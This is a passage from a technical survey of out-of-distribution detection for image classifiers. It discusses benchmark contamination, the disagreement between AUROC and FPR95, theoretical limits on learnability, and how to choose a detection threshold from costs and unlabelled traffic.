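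Plain Mahalanobis distance had the worst ImageNet results in the OpenOOD table above, but it comes close to ViM here. The different classifiers may explain this, rather than normalization, which the plain version doesn't use. Many of the newer classifiers were first trained on ImageNet-21K. Müller and Hein report results for several classifiers with and without this pretraining. With Mahalanobis++, pretraining lowered average FPR95 from 44.6 to 24.3 percent for ConvNeXt-B, from 40.1 to 26.7 percent for SwinV2-B, and from 46.7 to 32.5 percent for the transformer DeiT3-B. Normalization lowered FPR95 by an average of 7.6 points.

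Overlap between the OOD test classes and ImageNet-21K, as in SSB-hard, could explain part of the benefit but is unlikely to explain all of it. ConvNeXt-B improved just as much on NINCO, from 50.5 to 28.8 percent, even though more than half of NINCO's classes come from a collection of species intended to lie outside ImageNet-21K. The benefit was much smaller on the 655 ImageNet images, averaging 4.7 points over seven pairs of classifiers.

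A score with a good average can still do worse than another score on some kinds of OOD data. For the SwinV2-B with extra pretraining, Mahalanobis++ averaged an FPR95 of 26.7 percent and energy averaged 35.5 percent. On SSB-hard, however, Mahalanobis++ accepted 62.0 percent of the images and energy accepted 47.8 percent.

### How the classifier's training affects the ranking

In newer work, the best score still depends on the architecture. *DAVIS* modifies the features before another score uses them. Its modified features worked best with the nearest-neighbour score on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, and with energy-based scores such as SCALE on older convolutional networks, including ResNet-50.

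Even for a fixed architecture, the best choice of score depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* ranks 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. SCALE has the best average rank, 5.2, followed at 6.5 by GRAM, which compares statistics of the activations in many layers with their usual values. But SCALE, ASH and ReAct achieve their best or nearly their best results on the ResNet-50 with the original training, which is probably the network on which researchers developed them. GRAM and fDBD vary less, and their AUROC is on average only about 2 points lower on the other networks than on the original.

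A more accurate classifier can be worse for detection. One newer training recipe raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2 to 80.9 percent, but its average AUROC across all the scores and OOD datasets fell from 89.1 to 74.3. The recipe includes MixUp and CutMix, which blend training images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* shows that networks trained this way have more compressed features, in which ID and OOD data overlap more. For such networks, the paper recommends scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours and relative Mahalanobis distance.

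The ResNet-50 that Rozumnyi and colleagues used was also trained with a newer recipe. On it, ReAct accepted 96.9 percent of the OOD images, slightly more than the 95 percent expected from a random score. This result is weak evidence of how ReAct performs on a ResNet-50 with the original training.

Results from ImageNet classifiers are a weak guide to other tasks. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tested scores for CLIP on 17 kinds of ID data, and every score had an FPR95 of at least 89 percent on at least one of them. *MOOD* (2026) applied post-hoc scores to networks that predict the properties of materials. The best score that didn't learn from OOD examples had an average AUROC of 53 percent, barely better than guessing, though AUROC was close to 100 percent on some tests.

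### Familiar objects in OOD test sets

Some of the variation between datasets comes from errors in them. If an OOD image contains an ImageNet object, correctly accepting the image counts as a false positive. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets. Sometimes a whole class overlapped with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay". In other cases an ImageNet object appeared by chance, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

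Rozumnyi and colleagues later compared the full datasets with the cleaned samples from that inspection, using EVA02-L and the best score for each:

| OOD dataset | Images with an ImageNet object | FPR95, full dataset | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| IN1k-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
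| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |

Cleaning lowered the average over all 11 datasets from 22.6 to 12.2 percent. The cleaned samples have only 151 to 383 images each, but the drop is too large to be due to sampling error.

Contamination can also give poor detectors better scores. At 95 percent recall, a perfect detector would accept about 95 percent of the Places images that contain an ImageNet object and none of the others. Its measured FPR95 would be about 57 percent. EVA02-L scores better, at 25.3 percent, because it misses many of the objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues show the same problem with a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognized the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified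 the image as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so its detector rejected it, which counted as correct.

These errors also hide differences between scores. On a vision transformer, cleaning the Species images lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance.

As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images from 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. EVA02-L accepts 16.9 percent of them with its best detection score. Such checking is hard even for experts. The relabelling project behind the 655 ImageNet images had marked 474 pictures as showing no ImageNet class, but the later annotators found an ImageNet object in 197 of them.

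Another mistake is to test with an OOD class that the model learned during training. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this while testing a detector on scanned documents. Memos were the supposed OOD class, but they were also in the training data. The detector's AUROC was 32.6 percent, far below chance, because it correctly scored memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1 percent, and that of plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 55.5 to 93.7 percent.

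Balachandran also proposes a warning sign for this mistake. The sign is that a simple classifier trained with the correct labels separates the two groups almost perfectly, while every detector without those labels has an AUROC below 65 percent. In controlled tests, it appeared in 18 of 20 cases with the mistake and in 1 of 32 without it. An audit of 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets found no case of the mistake, so it probably doesn't affect the main benchmarks. The sign did appear for one pair, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, but Balachandran attributes this to the difficulty of the task.

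### When AUROC and FPR95 disagree

EVA02-L's best AUROC is 84.2 percent on the 655 ImageNet images and 83.3 percent on IN1k-OOD, so the two sets are about equally hard by that measure. But its lowest FPR95 is 65.0 percent on the ImageNet images and 48.2 percent on IN1k-OOD.

Differences in which score is best on each metric don't explain the disagreement. On the ImageNet images, relative Mahalanobis++ has an AUROC of 84.2 and accepts 65.0 percent of OOD inputs at 95 percent recall. On IN1k-OOD, NAC accepts only 48.2 percent, but its AUROC is also lower, at most 83.3, which is the highest of any score there.

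Contamination is a likely reason for part of this. Suppose the ID scores follow a normal distribution, as in the earlier examples, and consider two OOD datasets:

| OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 standard deviations below the ID scores, on average | 78% | 71% |
| Two thirds 2 standard deviations below, one third the same as ID | 78% | 56% |

The second dataset represents OOD data where a third of the images are really ID. Those images greatly lower the AUROC because each has an even chance of outscoring an ID image, but the detector still rejects most of the genuine OOD images at the 95 percent threshold. About a third of the images in IN1k-OOD are also really ID. On its cleaned sample, the best AUROC is 91.3 percent and the lowest FPR95 is 35.7 percent, so IN1k-OOD is then easier than the 655 ImageNet images by both metrics.

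Two scores can also accept nearly the same share of OOD images at 95 percent recall but have very different AUROCs. On the 655 images with EVA02-L, SCALE accepts 68.2 percent, and a score based on the angle between the features and the class means accepts 67.9 percent. Their AUROCs are 63.9 and 83.3 percent, respectively. The choice between them makes almost no difference at this threshold, but SCALE would do worse at most stricter thresholds because many more of the OOD images it accepts score higher than typical ID images.

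For six of the eight classifiers, the score with the lowest FPR95 was not the one with the highest AUROC, although most of these differences were small. So the AUROC rankings in *OpenOOD v1.5* may not hold exactly at 95 percent recall.

### How precise is a rate from 655 images?

For a fixed threshold and n independent OOD images, an estimated false positive rate p has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

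With p = 0.65 and n = 655, the standard error is 1.86 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 69 percent. The threshold adds very little uncertainty because it was estimated from 48,365 in-distribution images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the other datasets. The results varied about as much as the formula predicts. The ranking of the 21 scores changed little between subsets, except near the top. The gap of 16.8 points between the 655 ImageNet images and IN1k-OOD is about nine standard errors, so chance cannot explain it.

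Chance could easily explain which score ranked first. DINOv3-7B with relative Mahalanobis++ ranked first overall, accepting 64.4 percent of the images. EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ accepted 65.0 percent, or four more images. On any one classifier, the acceptance rates of the two best scores differed by at most 2.8 percentage points.

Because both detectors were tested on the same images, only the images they classify differently affect the difference between their rates. The standard error of that difference is therefore better suited to such comparisons than the standard error of a single rate. If the detectors classify a tenth of the 655 images differently, it is about 1.2 points. A lead of 2.8 points would then be fairly convincing, but a lead of 0.6 points would not.

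Images of the same class tend to get similar scores, so a larger dataset isn't always more informative. If NINCO's 5,879 images were independent, the standard error of EVA02-L's 16.9 percent would be 0.5 points. If the 64 classes were equally large and the detector accepted or rejected each class as a whole, the standard error for a new selection of classes would be 4.7 points. The actual standard error is between these two values. The 655 ImageNet images come from 522 classes, so the same correction would hardly change their standard error.

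## Can any score work against every unseen distribution?

No score is best against every distribution of unfamiliar inputs. For almost any detector, there is also an OOD distribution from which it accepts every input. Both results are easy to prove, but researchers disagree about how much they matter for the OOD data that users actually receive.

### The best score for a known OOD distribution

A user who knew the OOD distribution could write down the best possible score. Let p(x) be the density of the ID data and q(x) the density of the OOD data. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best score is their ratio:

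$$S^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

At any ID recall, no other rule with the same recall has a lower false positive rate. To prove this for 95 percent recall, let region A contain the inputs whose ratio is at least c, with c chosen to give that recall. Let B be any other region with at least 95 percent recall. Inside A, q(x) is at most p(x)/c, and outside A it is greater. Write P and Q for the shares of ID and OOD data in a region, and A∖B for the inputs in A but not in B. Then

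$$Q(A \setminus B) \;\le\; \frac{P(A \setminus B)}{c} \;\le\; \frac{P(B \setminus A)}{c} \;\le\; Q(B \setminus A)$$

The middle step holds because B contains at least as much ID data as A. The two regions share the rest of their inputs, so Q(A) ≤ Q(B).

### Two OOD distributions that need different scores

Suppose each input is a single number x, and the ID data follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two OOD distributions have the same shape but are centred on 3 and −3. For the first, the density ratio falls as x rises, so the best detector accepts everything below 1.645, while the best detector for the second accepts everything above −1.645.

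| Inputs accepted | ID recall | FPR95, OOD around 3 | FPR95, OOD around −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.645 | 95% | 9% | 100% |
| Above −1.645 | 95% | 100% | 9% |
| Between −1.96 and 1.96 | 95% | 15% | 15% |

The detector in the last row is the best against an even mixture of the two OOD distributions, so no detector can get below 15 percent on both.

Guarding both sides raises FPR95 by only 6 percentage points here, but the increase grows with the number of directions to guard. Suppose the ID data has 2,048 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data differs only by a shift of 3 in one direction. A user who knows the direction can get an FPR95 of 9 percent. If every direction is equally likely, the best rule is to accept inputs close to the mean, which is what thresholding the Mahalanobis distance does. Its FPR95 is about 93 percent, compared with 95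 percent for a random score.

### An OOD distribution that always passes

If an OOD distribution lies entirely inside a detector's acceptance region, the false positive rate is 100 percent, whatever the score or the network.

One such distribution is the 95 percent of ID data that the detector accepts, but nobody would want it to reject those inputs. Real unfamiliar images make a better example. Of the 655 mislabelled ImageNet images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, the best detector accepted 422 (64.4 percent). A test set of only those 422 images would give that detector an FPR95 of 100 percent.

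Raising the threshold shrinks the acceptance region, but the construction still works if even one unfamiliar input remains inside. The user would have to know which inputs could be OOD to rule out the construction.

### When is familiar data enough?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when an algorithm can learn to detect OOD data from ID data alone. They call detection learnable for a family of ID and OOD distribution pairs if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest its models allow as the ID data grows, at a single rate that holds for every pair. The error is a weighted average of the errors on ID and OOD data, where the weight on the OOD error, α, is the unknown share of OOD inputs.

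The algorithm sees neither the OOD data nor α, so its average error is a straight line in α. Detection is learnable only if the lowest possible error is a straight line too:

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here h ranges over the available models, and R is the error. The condition requires that a single model can come as close as desired to the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error at once. Overlap between the distributions usually prevents this. In the example with OOD data around 3, accepting everything gives no ID errors and rejecting everything gives no OOD errors, so the right-hand side is zero. But if half the inputs are OOD, even the best detector misclassifies 6.7 percent of all inputs.

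Fang and colleagues prove two main impossibility results:

- If the family contains every possible pair of distributions, detection is not learnable with any set of models that offers at least two different ways to accept and reject inputs.
- If the family contains every pair without overlap, detection is still not learnable under three conditions. The models have a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way), every input has some model that rejects it, and there is no limit on how many different inputs a model can accept.

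Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. That is normally enough for learning to succeed in ordinary classification, but not always in out-of-distribution detection.

They also prove that detection is learnable in more restricted settings:

- **A finite number of possible inputs.** If ID and OOD data never overlap, a large enough network can succeed. An algorithm could simply memorize the familiar inputs and reject everything else.
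- **A finite number of possible ID distributions.** With bounded inputs, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, one model can be nearly optimal on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.
- **Data that fills the input space.** Detection is learnable if ID and OOD data together cover the whole space with a density between fixed bounds, a perfect detector exists among the models, and the models have limited flexibility.
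- **Far-OOD data.** If every OOD input is more than some distance τ from all ID inputs, a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the lowest possible error. This requires a closed and bounded input space and ID classes that are themselves learnable.

The finite case formally covers digital images, but it is of little practical use because there are so many possible images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits.

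Fang and colleagues present some of these results as theoretical support for maximum softmax probability, ODIN and energy. The support is weaker for post-hoc detectors, because they prove that some algorithm can choose network weights that make these scores work, whereas a post-hoc detector has to use weights already trained for classification. They leave open whether detection is learnable for near-OOD data, which may overlap with ID data.

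A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the theory to AUROC. For detection to be learnable, the best AUROC against a mixture of two OOD distributions must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each. The example with OOD data around 3 and −3 fails this test because the best AUROC is 98.3 percent against either distribution alone but 96.7 percent against an even mixture.

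### What a known gap would allow

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement that the same amount of data be enough for every pair of ID and OOD distributions. Even then, and with no restriction on the models, no algorithm can learn detection for all non-overlapping pairs. Any finite sample of ID data is consistent with infinitely many pairs, and an algorithm that guards against all of them has to reject most ID data.

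They also show that no algorithm can guarantee an average error below α(1 − α) for all such pairs. If 10 percent of inputs are OOD, this limit is 9 percent, while accepting every input gives an error of 10 percent.

A known gap τ between ID and OOD data makes detection learnable in the relaxed sense. The algorithm accepts every input within τ of a training sample, so it never accepts an OOD input, and with enough samples it accepts nearly all ID inputs. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of −τ. The usual threshold, set at 95 percent ID recall, corresponds to some other distance cutoff. FPR95 is zero if that cutoff is no larger than τ, but ID data alone is not enough to determine τ. The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance, and a gap between images doesn't guarantee a gap between their features.

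Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results without a gap if the ID or the OOD density is sufficiently smooth and the user knows how smooth. They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind.

### What each detector assumes about OOD data

Some methods, such as outlier exposure, train the network with outliers that stand in for future OOD data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* works out what such methods would estimate with perfect training. A network that learns to tell ID data from outliers with density q̃ estimates the probability that an input is ID:

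$$P(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,p(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,p(x) + \alpha\,\tilde q(x)}$$

This probability rises with p(x)/q̃(x), so it ranks inputs exactly as the Neyman-Pearson ratio does when the real OOD data matches the outliers. Training the energy score with outliers leads to the same ranking, and so does adding an extra class for them and using its probability as the score. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give all classes equal probability on outliers, leads to a different score:

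$$P(\text{ID} \mid x)\left[\max_k P(k \mid x, \text{ID}) - \frac{1}{K}\right] + \frac{1}{K}$$

This also depends on how confident the classifier is about the class, so it relies less on the choice of outliers. The paper's experiments show the difference. The networks classified CIFAR-10, and the outliers came from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. The table gives FPR95:

| OOD test data | Maximum softmax probability, no outliers | Estimate of P(ID given x) | Outlier exposure |
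|---|---|---|---|
| New OpenImages photographs | 63.7% | 0.04% | 3.5% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 77.5% | 54.1% |

The estimate is almost perfect on the kind of data it was trained to reject, but worse than an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100.

Detectors that use no outliers also rely on assumptions about OOD data. Thresholding the density p(x) gives the same decisions as thresholding the ratio with a constant q, so it is optimal against uniform noise. There is little reason to expect that a rule for telling photographs from noise will also tell cats from unfamiliar animals. What counts as uniform also depends on how the data is represented, so thresholding the density of the features relies on a different assumption from thresholding the density of the pixels.

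The relative Mahalanobis score replaces uniform noise with its background distribution. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that such likelihood ratios are a principled approach and not just a fix for density scores.

The same reasoning applies to maximum softmax probability. It is the best possible score against an OOD distribution with density proportional to

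$$\frac{p(x)}{S_{\text{MSP}}(x)}$$

because dividing p(x) by this density gives back the score, up to a constant. Such a distribution consists of familiar data in which the inputs that confuse the classifier are more common than usual. Real images of new classes need not look like that.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on ID classes is fundamentally unsuited to detection. Logit-based scores measure how confident the classifier is in its choice among the known classes, and feature-based scores measure how unusual the features are, but neither measures whether the input came from another distribution. Training a classifier to separate cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may confidently label a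 dog as a truck.

In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95 percent accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7 percent. This is an extreme case, because a classifier needs few features to separate three classes this different.

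Li and colleagues therefore also tested four ImageNet classifiers. For each one, they trained a linear classifier on its features for both ID and OOD images, to estimate the best result any feature-based score could achieve. Even these linear classifiers could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better.

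A larger part of the error came from not knowing which of the 2,048 features in a real network matter. Using OOD images to choose between 32 and 256 directions for Mahalanobis distance raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the choice did not carry over to other data. On one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made textures and iNaturalist images harder to detect.

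Logit-based scores failed on both ID and OOD images. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are ID but get low-confidence predictions, and the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60 percent. Striped textures are OOD but got about the same confidence as ordinary ID images. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5 percent, and maximum logit, energy and entropy were all above 60 percent.

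One of their results is less convincing. They tested a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. When the OOD data were sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, FPR95 was between 95.0 and 95.7 percent, no better than a random score. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so this would count as a covariate shift in most image benchmarks, and accepting the pairs may be correct.

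Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- **An extra class for OOD data.** They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.
- **Outlier exposure.** It improved detection of most new classes, but lowered the classifier's accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes by more than 10 percent.
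- **Uncertainty about the network's weights.** Some methods average over many plausible sets of weights and look for disagreement. More ID data leaves fewer plausible sets, so detection got worse as the training data grew.

A more accurate model of the ID data doesn't necessarily help either. In one of their examples, the ID and OOD data follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model centred correctly on 0 gives an AUROC of 85.5 percent. Moving its centre far to the left makes it fit the ID data terribly, but raises the AUROC to 92.1 percent. The shift helps only because the OOD data is on the right. If the OOD mean were −2, the shifted model's AUROC would be 7.9 percent.

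Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on q(x), so such a method would still need an assumption about the OOD data. Their objection therefore applies to every detector built from ID data alone, not only to those based on classifiers.

### Does the worst case matter in practice?

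Real OOD data usually isn't chosen to defeat the detector. A product classifier that receives a holiday photograph, for example, doesn't face the worst case, and low error rates on many far-OOD datasets show that detection can work well. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems, which only rule out success against every distribution in a large family.

But OOD data can concentrate in the acceptance region without an adversary. Any system that filters inputs before they reach the detector could remove the easy cases, as the original labelling did for the 655 ImageNet images. Some users also face real adversaries, such as forgers, who can keep altering an input until the detector accepts it.

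Better features have produced large gains for maximum logit, even though critics say the score measures the wrong thing. In experiments by Li and colleagues, replacing a ResNet-50 with the largest DINOv2 network reduced the score's FPR95 from 80.4 to 44.8 percent on ImageNet-OOD and from 54.4 to 34.4 percent on textures.

Some gains from pretraining may not extend to new kinds of data. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K. When Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, the best ones pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, although their ID accuracy hardly differed.

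Even with better features, there is still the question of which ones the detector should use. With the largest DINOv2 network, the best standard score still did worse on ImageNet-OOD than Mahalanobis distance with directions chosen using OOD images. Information about the OOD data also helped the vision-language models, whose lowest FPR95 on the 655 images fell to 6.0 percent when they were given the true names of the unknown classes.

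Few papers have responded directly to Li and colleagues. Balachandran describes their argument as complementary to work on mistakes in benchmarks, and reports a similar gap between detectors and a classifier trained with the correct ID and OOD labels in 19 tests without such mistakes. The tests used 77 numbers that describe how a network's output changes when parts of it are switched off. The classifier, which was linear, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 87 to 100 percent, and no detector without the labels matched it. The gap varied widely. For scanned scientific documents, the classifier reached 95.9 percent and the best detector 86.2 percent. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 88.2 percent and no detector exceeded 60 percent.

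## Is 95 percent the right operating point, and how else can one be chosen?

The best recall depends on how common OOD inputs are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. The 95 percent rule doesn't depend on either, so it suits some users but is badly wrong for others.

### What the threshold does when OOD inputs are rare

Suppose a detector accepts 95 percent of ID inputs and 30 percent of OOD inputs, and 10,000 inputs arrive:

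| OOD share of inputs | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs rejected | OOD share of rejected inputs | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 7 | 1% | 3 |
| 1% | 495 | 70 | 12% | 30 |
| 10% | 450 | 700 | 61% | 300 |

When 1 percent of inputs are OOD, a person who checks the rejected inputs finds about seven ID inputs for every OOD one. A better score would help little. Out of 10,000 inputs, even a perfect score would reject 495 ID inputs along with all 100 OOD inputs, so only 17 percent of the rejected inputs would be OOD. Reducing false alarms requires raising the ID recall.

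Only 0.3 percent of the accepted inputs are OOD, compared with 1 percent of the whole stream. Whether that reduction is worth 495 false alarms depends on how harmful a missed OOD input is compared with a false alarm.

### The threshold with the lowest cost

Let π be the share of OOD inputs, c_r the cost of rejecting an ID input, and c_a the cost of accepting an OOD input. The average cost per input at threshold λ is

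$$C(\lambda) = (1-\pi)\, c_r\, F_{\text{in}}(\lambda) + \pi\, c_a \left(1 - F_{\text{out}}(\lambda)\right)$$

Raising λ slightly makes the detector reject a few more inputs of both kinds. At the best threshold, the extra false alarms cost exactly as much as the extra OOD rejections save. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{f_{\text{in}}(\lambda)}{f_{\text{out}}(\lambda)} = \frac{\pi\, c_a}{(1-\pi)\, c_r}$$

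where f_in and f_out are the densities of the ID and OOD scores. If the ratio on the left rises steadily with the score, at most one threshold satisfies the equation, and it is the best one. The calibration set supplies only f_in. The user also needs the two costs, the OOD share and the density of the OOD scores.

The normal example shows how much these quantities matter. With OOD scores 2 standard deviations below the ID scores, the usual threshold accepts 36 percent of OOD inputs. The table counts a false alarm as a cost of 1:

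| OOD share | Cost of accepting an OOD input | Best ID recall | FPR there | Cost per 1,000 inputs | Cost at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 98% | 56% | 72 | 86 |
| 1% | 100 | 84% | 16% | 316 | 411 |
| 10% | 10 | 83% | 15% | 301 | 406 |
| 10% | 100 | 42% | 1% | 660 | 3,658 |

In the last row, the usual threshold costs four times as much as rejecting every input, which would cost 900. In the first row, the usual threshold is slightly too strict.

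A user who picks 95 percent without weighing the two types of error still implicitly assumes how much worse one is than the other. In this example, when 1 percent of inputs are OOD, 95 percent is the best recall if accepting an OOD input is 27 times as bad as a false alarm. When 10 percent are OOD, it is the best recall if accepting one is about 2.5 times as bad.

The formula also gives every mistake of the same kind the same cost, although some OOD inputs are more dangerous to accept than others.

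### Other fixed choices

A user who knows only the ID data can still choose the recall by the number of false alarms that people can handle. If 10,000 inputs arrive each day and staff have time for about 100 false alarms, the recall has to be 99 percent. In the same normal example, with 1 percent of the 10,000 inputs OOD, the options are:

| ID recall | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted, of 100 | OOD share of rejected inputs |
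|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,980 | 12 | 4% |
| 90% | 990 | 24 | 7% |
| 95% | 495 | 36 | 11% |
| 99% | 99 | 63 | 27% |

A recall of 99 percent is also harder to set accurately, because the threshold depends on the lowest 1 percent of the calibration scores. With 1,000 calibration images, the false alarm rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of the 1 percent target.

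Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, note that papers typically report results at 95 percent ID recall and sometimes at 80. They also compared ODIN's results on a CIFAR-10 classifier at 95 percent and about 80 percent ID recall. Lowering the recall roughly quadrupled the false alarm rate. It cut the share of house-number images accepted from 50.9 to 17.0 percent, a drop of 34 percentage points, but the share of TinyImageNet images accepted fell only from 4.3 to 0.5 percent, a drop of about 4 points.

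### AUTC: comparing scores over all thresholds

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also argue that a good score should tolerate a badly placed threshold, and they propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to measure this. AUTC requires scores between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning less familiar. One curve shows the share of ID inputs rejected at each threshold, and another shows the share of OOD inputs accepted. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves, so lower is better, and a random score gets 50 percent.

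In one invented example, two detectors have AUROCs of 99.0 and 98.5 percent. The second has the better (lower) AUTC, 20.9 percent against 27.1 percent, because its ID and OOD scores are farther apart.

AUTC is simpler than it looks. The area under the first curve equals the average ID score, and the area under the second equals one minus the average OOD score, so

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - \left(\text{average OOD score} - \text{average ID score}\right)}{2}$$

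For ODIN with TinyImageNet, the averages are 0.78 and 0.45, which gives the published AUTC of 33.6 percent. The metric therefore depends only on these two averages and doesn't measure how many OOD inputs score like in-distribution ones.

AUTC also depends on the scale of the scores. If every ID input scores 0.45 and every OOD input 0.55, AUTC is 45 percent. An increasing function that moves these scores to 0.05 and 0.95 lowers AUTC to 5 percent, although the detector's decisions stay the same.

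Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations, weights both kinds of error equally, and rewards extreme scores even when a user would prefer scores that work as probabilities. They recommend reporting error rates at a fixed threshold alongside AUTC. AUTC can help compare scores, but it does not select an operating point.

### What unlabelled traffic reveals

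A detector in use processes real OOD inputs, so its traffic should contain some information about the missing quantities. The simplest thing to watch is the acceptance rate:

$$A = 0.95\,(1-\pi) + \pi \cdot \text{FPR95}$$

Suppose it falls from 95 to 90 percent. Several explanations fit:

| Explanation | OOD share of rejected inputs | OOD share of accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No OOD inputs, but ID recall has fallen to 90% | 0% | 0% |
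| 5.3% OOD inputs, FPR of 0% | 53% | 0% |
| 10% OOD inputs, FPR of 45% | 55% | 5% |
| 50% OOD inputs, FPR of 85% | 75% | 47% |

If ID recall is still 95 percent, at least 5.3 percent of the inputs must be OOD, but the acceptance rate gives no useful upper limit on that share. It is also a poor way to detect a small share of OOD inputs. With 1 percent OOD inputs and an FPR of 30 percent, acceptance falls by only 0.65 points, about as much as ID recall can differ from 95 percent by chance when the threshold is set on 1,000 calibration images.

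The full distribution of scores contains more information than the acceptance rate. Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, observe that the scores of mixed in-distribution and OOD data often form two humps. They measure the distance between the humps and use a linear regression to predict the detector's AUROC from it. They fit the regression on 150 known OOD datasets mixed with CIFAR-10 and test it on 50 others.

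The two simplest versions of the method get worse when the humps overlap or the ID and OOD shares are unequal. A third version, which estimates the ID hump from held-out ID data, performs better in these cases. Zhang and colleagues report that their method still works on sets of 50 images, but their standard test sets are half OOD. In a stream with 1 percent OOD inputs, about six in ten batches of 50 images would contain no OOD images.

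No analysis of unlabelled scores can separate the explanations in every case. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proves this by constructing two situations that produce exactly the same distribution of scores. In the first, there are no OOD inputs, but some ID inputs have begun to score lower. In the second, the ID inputs have not changed, but OOD inputs have arrived that score like the least familiar ID inputs.

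The first two rows of the table can be such a pair. A user who assumes the first row is true might lower the threshold until the detector again rejects only 5 percent of the stream. If the second row is true instead, the detector then accepts half of the OOD inputs.

A user can still control false alarms without labels, but the detector may then miss many OOD inputs. Suppose at most 10 percent of inputs are OOD, and the detector rejects the 4.5 percent of inputs with the lowest scores. Even if every rejected input is ID, the detector rejects at most 5 percent of the ID inputs. But if 10 percent of inputs are OOD, it can reject at most 45 percent of those.

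Balachandran builds a method on this idea, with an allowance for sampling error. The method can estimate the maximum OOD share from the stream, but the guarantee then needs an extra assumption about how OOD inputs score. In tests where ID data had drifted and the target was a 10 percent false alarm rate, the actual rate averaged 4.2 percent. In the median case, the method caught 67 percent as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with correctly labelled data.

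### Learning the threshold from human labels

The scores alone can't distinguish the rows of the table, so someone has to label inputs as in-distribution or OOD. Labeling only rejected inputs would separate the first row from the others, but it would barely separate the second from the third, where 53 and 55 percent of the rejected inputs are OOD. Separating those two requires labeling accepted inputs too.

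Vishwakarma and colleagues do both, with the aim of keeping the false positive rate at or below 5 percent.

1. The threshold starts so high that experts label every input.
2. After that, experts label every input that scores at or below the current threshold. The detector accepts the others, and experts label a random share p of them, 20 percent in the experiments.
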